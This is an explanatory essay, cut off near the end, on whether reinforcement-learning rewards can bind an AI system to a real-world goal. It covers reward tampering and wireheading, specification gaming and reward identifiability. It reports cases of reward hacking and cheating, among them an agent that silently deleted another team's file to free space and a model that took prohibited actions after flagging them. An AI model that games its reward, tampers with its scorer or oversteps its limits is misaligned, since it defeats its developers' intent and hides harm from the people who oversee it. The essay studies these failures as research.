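# Whether a reward signal can tie an AI system to a particular goal in the world

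## What a reward signal is and what it would mean to tie it to a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high rewards become more frequent. Engineers use the method to control robots, play board games and turn raw language models into assistants.

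In nearly every application, the reward is a number that stands for something else. People who train a chess program want it to win games, and they give it +1 for a win only as a means to that. AI safety researchers have long asked whether such a number can tie a system to the outcome it stands for, so that the trained system pursues the outcome itself, even when the reward and the outcome diverge. They have meant several different things by this question, and distinguishing them requires defining some terms.

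### States, actions and returns

The standard formal picture is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's main textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), distinguishes an agent, which learns and decides, from an environment, which is everything else. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $S_t$ and the agent picks an action $A_t$. One step later, the agent receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and faces a new state. The state must contain everything about the past that bears on the future. Real systems rarely have access to all of that information, and the information they do get, such as a camera frame or a thermometer reading, is called an observation. The policy, written $\pi$, maps what the system has observed to what it does, usually by giving a probability for each possible action.

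*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a first example. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random and the temperature swings. Over many trials, the policy learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

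Suppose a thermostat that learns is given a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise. That rule is the reward function. The reward signal is the stream of ones and zeros that reaches the learning algorithm. The distinction matters even in a thermostat, because a warm hand on the sensor can change the signal without changing the rule or the room's temperature.

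What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. A thermostat that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Without discounting its return would be infinite, which is one reason to use $\gamma$. Since the environment and the policy may both involve chance, the formal aim is a policy with the highest *expected* return. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the same objective for current machines.

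The designers have to express everything they want through $R$. Sutton and Barto list some typical choices: a robot learning to walk gets reward in proportion to its forward motion, one that should escape a maze gets −1 per time step, and one that collects empty soda cans gets +1 per can. They also warn against rewarding intermediate steps, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game.

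### Where the reward comes from

In the textbook picture, the reward comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's own motors and sensors. It also includes the reward, even though they grant that the reward is presumably computed somewhere inside the robot's body. Their reason is that the reward defines the task, so it must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily", though the agent may know exactly how it is computed.

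The assumption that an agent cannot tamper with its reward function is harmless for a chess program, whose moves cannot normally reach the code that scores the game. For a machine that acts in the world, it is a claim about hardware and may be false. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer. It takes input from sensors, and users may have a channel for correcting it. The computer, sensors and users are all part of the environment, and nothing in the mathematics prevents a robot from interfering with them. If anything does, it is a physical barrier, such as a locked door, or the robot's lack of skill.

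The true reward is the one that would express what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the one their program computes. Everitt and colleagues similarly distinguish the intended reward from the reward the agent observes, because they doubt the formalism's standard assumption that maximising the observed reward amounts to doing the task.

### What the reward does during training

A reward changes nothing until some algorithm uses it. In policy-gradient methods, the family behind most reinforcement learning on language models, the use is quite direct. Write $\theta$ for the policy's adjustable parameters, which in a neural network are its connection weights. The system plays through an episode under its current policy. The algorithm then works out the return that followed each action and changes the parameters by

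$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that would most increase that probability, and the return scales the step in that direction. A large return makes the action much more likely in similar situations, a return of zero leaves its probability unchanged, and a negative return makes it less likely.

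A robot at a junction might have a single parameter $\theta$ and go right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50% at $\theta = 0$. If it goes right and the return is 1, the gradient term is 0.5, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the parameter moves to 0.05 and the probability of going right rises to about 51.2%. In practice the algorithm first subtracts a baseline, often an estimate of the average return, so that a return below the baseline makes the action that led to it less likely. With a baseline of 0.5, going left for a return of 0 also makes the robot more likely to go right.

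The reward enters this procedure only as a multiplier. The policy does not take it as an input and need not contain any estimate of it, so if someone turns the reward off after training, the robot behaves as before. The update also works only on actions the system took, so a much better way of getting reward that the robot never tried has no direct influence on its parameters.

A planning agent uses reward in another way. It has a model that predicts which state $\hat s$ will follow each action and a second model, $\hat r$, that predicts the reward. Before acting it searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total:

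$$\max_{a_t, \ldots, a_{t+n}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{n} \gamma^k \, \hat r(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

This agent chooses actions by their predicted reward, so it can pick an action it has never tried because its model predicts a high reward. If the model covers the sensor and the computer as well as the room, the agent judges plans that get reward by acting on the sensor by the same standard as plans that get it by changing the room.

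Many real systems mix the two. Some learn to predict the return of each action and take the one with the highest prediction. Others learn a model of the environment and then train a policy inside it. *Physical AI* notes that this adds easily generated experience, but only as far as the model's coverage extends. Knowing that a system was trained by reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to tell whether it has any internal quantity that stands for reward.

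### How language models get their rewards

For language models the set-up is usually simpler than for robots. In Lambert's account the prompt plays the part of the state and the whole response counts as a single action. One reward arrives at the end, for the response as a whole, and there is no discounting. The policy does not start from random behaviour but from a model that has already learned to continue human text, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from it:

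$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. When a model works over many turns, calling tools and reading the results, developers can treat the task as a longer episode like the robot's.

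A grader is anything that produces $r$, such as a person, a test suite or another model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chat assistants possible, uses a neural network called a reward model to score responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to assign scores so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people will prefer. Under the usual formula, a response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed, by Lambert's count. The reward signal in such training is a neural network's estimate of how a person would judge a text, which is different from whether the text helped its reader.

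When a program can check the answer, developers base the reward on that check instead of estimating it. The grader may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, and for code it runs tests. *MAS-OPD* (2026), on training teams of models, gives a typical formula, in which the team's reward is the fraction of a fixed set of tests that the submitted program passes. A program that passes 17 tests out of 20 earns 0.85. The model that writes the code also gets a separate score, for which somebody had to choose the weights: 0.8 on the tests and 0.1 on each of two sanity checks. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes, automatic checking makes it easier to verify an outcome but does not determine what to reward or how much, and developers may also want to reward style or brevity.

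For open-ended tasks, many developers now write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies as judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the resulting reward as a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the judge's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Because the criteria are ordinary sentences, they can be vague, and the model being trained can exploit their wording.

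A single training pipeline often combines several graders. The one in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses exact matching for problems with one right answer, learned reward models for free-form answers, and test cases in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) for code. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a Chinese model family, kept rules and test cases for easily checked tasks. For the rest, it replaced conventional reward models with rubrics and used the network under training as its own judge. It reports robust scoring from few human annotations. This arrangement fits the textbook picture less well, because the reward for those tasks comes from the same parameters that the reward is changing.

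### The diamond robot

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. *MONA* (2025) uses a related world with a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent can collect the reward for more than one box by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view.

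Suppose the agent is a robot in a warehouse, where a camera looks down on a marked goal area. Whenever the camera image shows that a diamond has arrived there, a program writes a 1 into a computer's memory. Otherwise it writes a 0. The learning algorithm reads that memory. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, and after long training the robot delivers them reliably.

A chain of causes thus connects the diamond to the update: a stone on the floor, a report from the camera, a number in memory, and a change in the robot's parameters. As long as everything works, the links all match, and the robot's past behavior fits at least four accounts of what it is after. It may be after delivered diamonds, the camera's report, or the number in memory. Or it may have none of these goals, only a habit that happened to earn reward, such as pushing shiny objects to the east wall, where the goal area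 always was.

Which of these the robot is "after" depends on what it would do if one link could occur without the others.

| What the robot is after | A glass copy would fool the camera | The camera is off | The robot can write to the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds delivered | Ignores the glass | Goes on delivering diamonds | Leaves the memory alone |
| The camera's report | Delivers glass if that is easier | Turns the camera on, or stops | Leaves the memory alone |
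| The number in memory | Delivers glass, unless writing is easier | Looks for another way to get a 1 | Writes a 1 |
| Habit: shiny things to the east wall | Pushes the glass as well | Carries on as before | Takes no notice |

Only the robot in the top row has the external goal the designers hoped for, meaning a preference about the state of the world rather than about its own inputs or reward. This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a camera's output and a number in memory are also part of the world. The diamonds differ from these because whether they are in the goal area does not depend on anything the robot receives.

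No single column distinguishes all four robots. A robot that pushes glass could be pursuing the camera's report or shiny things. If none of the three situations came up in training, all four robots could have earned the same rewards, which would have given the policy-gradient update no basis for favoring one over another.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-known example of the habit, in which a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. For a coding model, the four candidates would be roughly software that does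 what the user needs, tests that pass, a high recorded score, and a way of writing code that usually earned reward. The paper notes that a model that pursues the grader's judgement and a model that pursues the intended objective behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

### Three questions in one

Whether the reward can tie the robot to diamonds now breaks into parts that need separate answers.

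The reward function "1 per delivery" may not express what the designers mean, even if the camera and computer work perfectly and the robot can't tamper with either. The robot could collect reward all day by carrying the same diamond out and in again. The question is whether the designers could state their goal with any rule that assigns numbers to what happens.

Even if the reward function is right and the robot is a planner that chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward, it might pursue the signal instead of the diamonds. The textbook prevents this by placing the reward computation out of the agent's reach. In the warehouse the robot can reach it, and a capable planner might write ones into memory because it predicts more reward from that than from hauling diamonds. This is usually called wireheading.

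Sutton and Barto write that "the agent always learns to maximize its reward". This is a reasonable description of the algorithm's objective. It is a further claim that the trained system itself optimises reward, and some researchers deny it. On their view, reward in the policy-gradient formula is a number that shapes the system's dispositions, and which dispositions result is an empirical question.

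If training does not produce reward maximisers, proofs about what reward maximisers would do to their cameras may have little bearing on the systems people actually build. If it does, even a flawless reward function could produce a robot that wants the reward signal rather than diamonds. A reward might therefore tie a system to diamonds in two different ways. In the first, the system wants reward, the function states the goal correctly, and something stops the system from settling for the signal. In the second, the system never wants reward, but training on reward leaves it wanting diamonds. Many dispositions can earn reward, so success in the second way would depend less on protecting the signal than on which of those dispositions the training updates strengthen.

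## Whether a reward function can state the goal its designers intend

The diamond robot's designers could repair the rule "1 per delivery" by counting each diamond only once. Whether a correct rule exists for every goal is partly a mathematical question, and much of the field long assumed that the answer was yes. Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook, stated this assumption in 2004, writing that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. If it is true, designers who know what they want can always find numbers that make the behaviour they want score highest.

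### Goals that no reward on states and actions expresses

To test the hypothesis, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can describe her task by listing the policies she would accept, by ranking policies as great, good or to be avoided, or by ranking trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, she might rank trajectories that reach the goal safely in under thirty steps first, and those that reach a halfway point in under twenty second.

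Alice must then turn the task into a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The function expresses a list of acceptable policies if every policy on the list has a higher expected return than every policy off it. It expresses a ranking if the returns follow the same order. Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

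One of their cases is small enough to prove by hand. Suppose a robot alternates between two loading bays, East and West, regardless of its actions. At each visit it puts either red or blue labels on the crates. The designers want the two bays to use different colours and don't care which bay gets which. Of the four possible policies, written with the East colour first, RB and BR are acceptable and RR and BB are not.

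Let $e_x$ be the reward for using colour $x$ at East and $w_y$ the reward for colour $y$ at West. Starting from East, the return is

$$V(xy) = e_x + \gamma w_y + \gamma^2 e_x + \gamma^3 w_y + \cdots = \frac{e_x + \gamma w_y}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Each of the four rewards appears once in the acceptable pair and once in the unacceptable pair, so

$$V(RB) + V(BR) = V(RR) + V(BB)$$

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are equal whatever the four rewards are, so no Markov reward function expresses this task.

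The designers could pick RB and give 1 for red at East and 1 for blue at West. RB then has the highest return, and a robot that maximises return does something acceptable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal. But by rewarding RB, the designers reward one way of reaching their goal without stating the goal itself. BR is just as good but has the lowest return. If East runs out of red labels, the robot's best remaining option under this reward is blue at both bays, which the designers wanted to avoid.

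Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, but no single function that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know where an agent will work before writing its reward function.

They also give an algorithm that takes a known environment and a task, and either finds a reward function for the task or shows that none exists. They ran it on random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no reward function, and lists of less similar policies were less likely to have one. Random lists are a poor sample of the tasks people care about, so these results are little evidence of how often a designer would face a task with no reward function.

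### What a goal has to be like

A list of policies is an odd way to describe a goal, since it already contains the solution. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start instead from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They identify five conditions, or axioms, on such preferences:

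- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Ties are allowed.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
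- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on game theory in the 1940s. They guarantee a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks all lotteries correctly. That is already enough for a reward of some kind, because designers could pay the agent at every step the amount by which $u$ has just changed. Such a reward may depend on the whole history, however. With the fifth axiom, the reward for a step depends on that step alone, and the utility of a history unrolls one step at a time:

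$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward and discount of this form exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. They also published the theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer checks step by step.

The loading bays violate the fifth axiom because the better continuation at West depends on the color at East: blue is better after red, and red is better after blue. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or erase the difference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse it.

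The designers can easily fix this by enlarging the state. If the state includes the last label the robot used, they can give a reward of 1 whenever the new label differs from it. RB and BR then earn 1 at every visit after the first, and RR and BB earn nothing. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) similarly adds a running total of past reward to the state, which allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

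Abel and colleagues point out that rewards on histories are hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows very rapidly with their length. The agent may also have to build the memory itself, for instance by writing notes. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents learn such habits poorly from reward, because a note earns no reward when the agent writes it and standard algorithms treat its later benefit largely as noise. This is an objection to learning from reward alone, and the enlarged reward function could still state the goal correctly.

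More memory does not help with goals that break the other axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mainly questions the completeness axiom. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are not comparable, so one outcome may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. A reward function ranks such outcomes anyway. Designers who write a rubric with weights for honesty and kindness have settled how much kindness a given amount of honesty is worth, even if they had no view on it.

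Independence fails for some ordinary goals. Suppose the designers want as many deliveries as possible, provided that the robot breaks no more than one crate a day on average. Under plan A, the robot makes 5 deliveries and breaks 1 crate a day. Under plan B, it makes 10 deliveries and breaks 2 crates, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the robot stays parked on half of all days, chosen at random. Plan A then averages 5 deliveries and 1 broken crate every two days, while plan B averages 5 deliveries and 1 broken crate every day. Both plans are now within the limit, so B is better. Adding the same chance of staying parked to both plans has reversed the preference, which cannot happen if plans are ranked by the expected sum of a single reward.

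Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis does not cover such constrained goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues instead that the hypothesis fails for biological agents, the ones we know best, because their drives are often minimum requirements.

Continuity fails when designers regard some outcome as so bad that no chance of it is worth taking. If they set a penalty of a million points for injuring someone and a reward of 1 point per diamond, the robot would still accept any risk of injury below one in a million for one more diamond. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that a goal of this kind needs a reward with two parts, where the agent compares plans on safety first and uses the other part only to break ties. Taken literally, this means the robot never delivers anything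 if staying parked is always slightly safer than moving, so many designers who say that safety comes first would probably settle for the large penalty.

Other ways of stating goals also have limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several of them, including temporal logic, which uses formulas such as "eventually the robot reaches the goal". Temporal logic can express the loading-bay task. But when nothing is random, a formula is either true or false of each policy, so it cannot rank three policies from best to worst.

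I would read these results too pessimistically if I considered only the counterexamples, but I also need to consider what a history contains to avoid being too optimistic.

A designer with consistent preferences and enough available memory can usually find a reward function that fits those preferences. But the histories in Bowling and colleagues' theorem consist of observations. If a robot's camera cannot distinguish a diamond from a glass copy, delivering either one produces the same history, so a preference between histories cannot favour the diamond. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards that a designer computes from the designer's own observations, which may cover more than the robot's, so the reward can track the world as far as the designer can observe it.

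### When a proxy is safe to maximise

The numbers in a reward function have no meaning individually. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare them to the symbols of a language and say that their meaning lies in the preferences they express. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the preferences between policies unchanged. A proxy reward therefore doesn't have to match the true reward number for number, and it might be enough that they never rank two policies in opposite orders.

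Skalse and colleagues made this precise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

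In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1, which defines the true reward. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward. If the proxy also gives 1 for the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, it is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

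This no longer holds when the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to sometimes cleaning the attic raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same return. The proof is short when a robot can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the two functions never conflict and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best on both and one that is worst on both, and let $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best with probability $\lambda$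 and the worst otherwise. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same true return as some mixture $\pi_\alpha$ and the same proxy return as some mixture $\pi_\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than $\pi$ on one function and a lower return on the other, which is a conflict. So $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies the same way.

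The result holds even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. For any finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy exists.

This result is a problem for narrow rewards. "Deliver diamonds" is a proxy for everything the designers care about, including the people in the warehouse, and it omits most of that. But the definition of hackability is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats a loss of a thousandth of a point the same as a disaster. It also includes pairs of policies that no training run would come across. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

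Later work has sought a more usable definition of reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that a definition should cover only proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the strict definition but applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises the repaired proxy.

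Experiments suggest that the problem is common but not universal. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and others, who wrote deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the proxy return and the true return rise together at first, but then the true return suddenly collapses while the proxy return keeps rising. Good early results on a proxy are therefore weak evidence that further training on it is safe.

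### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Designers often add small rewards for progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end learns slowly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use an example with only three states to show how badly such rewards can work.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts by waiting for a truck, which arrives with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Waiting earns nothing. When a truck comes, the robot stands at the truck's door and loses 1 point per step for the energy it uses. It can then hand over a diamond for $M$ points and go back to waiting, or it can keep standing at the door. The designers want the robot to earn the highest average reward per step.

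Let $\epsilon$ be 0.01 and $M$ be 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 of waiting, one at the door and one for the handover. It earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers give 5 points for each step at the door instead of taking 1 away, since being there is progress towards delivery. A full round then earns 105 proxy points, or about 1.03 per step, but standing at the door forever earns 5 per step. The robot that maximises the proxy never hands over a diamond. Its average true reward is −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

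With these numbers, any bonus above 0.99 points, which is less than 1% of the reward for a delivery, has the same effect as a bonus of 5.

The result depends on the long wait. If a truck came every 10 steps on average, a full round would earn 8.75 proxy points per step and the robot would deliver. A bonus of one twentieth of the main reward keeps the robot from delivering only when the average wait is longer than 19 steps. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive in this way when the agent can't return often to states with high reward and can stay in, or keep returning to, states that are useful only as a means.

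Their theorem covers a whole family of such mistakes. The value $V_*$ of a state is, roughly, how much better than average the future looks from there under the best policy. Suppose the proxy mixes the true reward with this value:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

The proxy leads to the worst possible average however small the share $\beta$ is, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. At $\beta = 0.1$, the proof shows that $M$ above 900 and an average wait of more than 30 steps are enough. A reward function that a program learns from people's choices can contain the same error, because people often choose things for what they lead to.

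The theorem applies only to this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real rewards to mix means and ends less neatly. But they cite older cases with a similar pattern. In a 1998 experiment, an agent steering a simulated bicycle received rewards for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it indefinitely.

Andrew Ng and colleagues published a fix for hand-written bonuses in 1999. Designers assign each state a number and reward the change in that number, so the agent loses by moving away from the goal whatever it gained by approaching it. The robot would get 5 points for reaching the door, nothing for standing there, and −5 for leaving. Over a full round the bonuses cancel, and the ranking of policies does not change.

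### Specification gaming, from CoastRunners to current models

The best-known case of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play it. They wanted the agent to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The agent learned to drive in circles and keep hitting the same targets without finishing the course. Nobody had tampered with the score, and the agent was very good at the task the reward function specified.

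With language models, the equivalent is often code that passes the tests without doing the job. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates for Google's two models differ by a factor of almost eight, so training on reward does not inevitably produce a high rate.

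Gray Swan's category includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect, as well as specification gaming, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The deletion would have counted as a success under a reward for free space.

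The rates come from 25 scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, and they may not hold for other work. They also cannot show why a model cheats less, since its developer may have written better reward functions or trained against cheating in some other way.

Tests in other settings look less reassuring. Britain's AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating when it went outside the scope of an evaluation or took an action that the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that every model in the institute's cybersecurity evaluations cheated by this definition. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns in its reasoning about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. The institute used a language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the search can miss cases.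 It warns that the harm could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect.

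## Why behaviour and feedback do not single out one reward function

Designers who cannot write down the reward function they want can try to learn it from people. They can watch someone do the task and work out what that person seems to want, or they can show people pairs of attempts and ask which is better, as developers do when they train reward models for chat assistants. Either method produces a reward function that fits the data, but many others usually fit equally well, and some of those would make a system behave quite differently in a new setting. Researchers use the term "identifiability" for the extent to which data single out one reward function.

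### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They suggested using it to teach machines by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because all policies then have the same return and whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a program could also give 1 for each action the demonstrator took and 0 for every other action. This reward also fits perfectly, but designers learn nothing from it beyond what they saw.

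Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but a demonstrator's real goal may leave several courses of action nearly tied, and the rule would then pick the wrong reward function.

### Potential shaping

Ng and colleagues' 1999 fix for hand-written bonuses has an awkward consequence here. Because such bonuses never alter which policy is best, nobody can detect them by watching the best policy. Write $\Phi(s)$ for the number that the designers assign to state $s$, called its potential. The new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

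$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, each potential after the first appears twice, once added at the end of a step and once subtracted at the start of the next, with the same discount. These pairs cancel, which leaves

$$G' = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \left[ R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot do anything about the state it starts in, so every policy loses or gains the same amount. (If episodes end, the final state needs a potential of 0.)

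Suppose a corridor has three rooms: West, Middle and Dock. From West or Middle, a robot can move one room east or west, except that moving west from West leaves it where it is. The reward function $R$ gives 1 for reaching the Dock, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. We then assign Middle a potential of 10 and the other two rooms a potential of 0.

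| Move | $R$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| West to Middle | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| West to West | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to Dock | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Middle to West | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Under both reward functions, the best policy is to head for the Dock from wherever the robot is, even though anyone who read $R'$ without knowing its origin would guess that its author wanted the robot in Middle and away from the Dock. Under $R'$, going straight from West to the Dock returns $9 + 0.9 \times (-9) = 0.9$, the same as under $R$. A robot already in Middle gets −9 for going straight to the Dock, but $-10 + 8.1 - 7.29 = -9.19$ if it first goes to West and back.

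In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes to a reward function that are guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. Many other changes preserve it in a single environment.

### What each kind of data leaves open

How much ambiguity remains about the reward function depends on the kind of data used to infer it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised this ambiguity for many kinds of data, assuming that designers have unlimited amounts of each. If two reward functions would have produced the same data, no learning method can distinguish them using that data. This ambiguity is harmless if both functions lead to the same policy in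 the end.

Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose a warehouse worker can move diamonds with a red cart or a blue cart, and each cart tips over on one trip in ten and breaks its diamond. One reward function gives 1 for an intact diamond and 0 for a broken one, so the average reward per trip is 0.9. Another gives 0 for an intact diamond and 9 for a broken one, so the average is also 0.9. A worker who considers only average reward would behave the same way under either function. Then someone repairs the blue cart so that it never tips. The blue cart now has the higher average under the first function (1 against 0.9), while the red cart has the higher average under the second (0.9 against 0).

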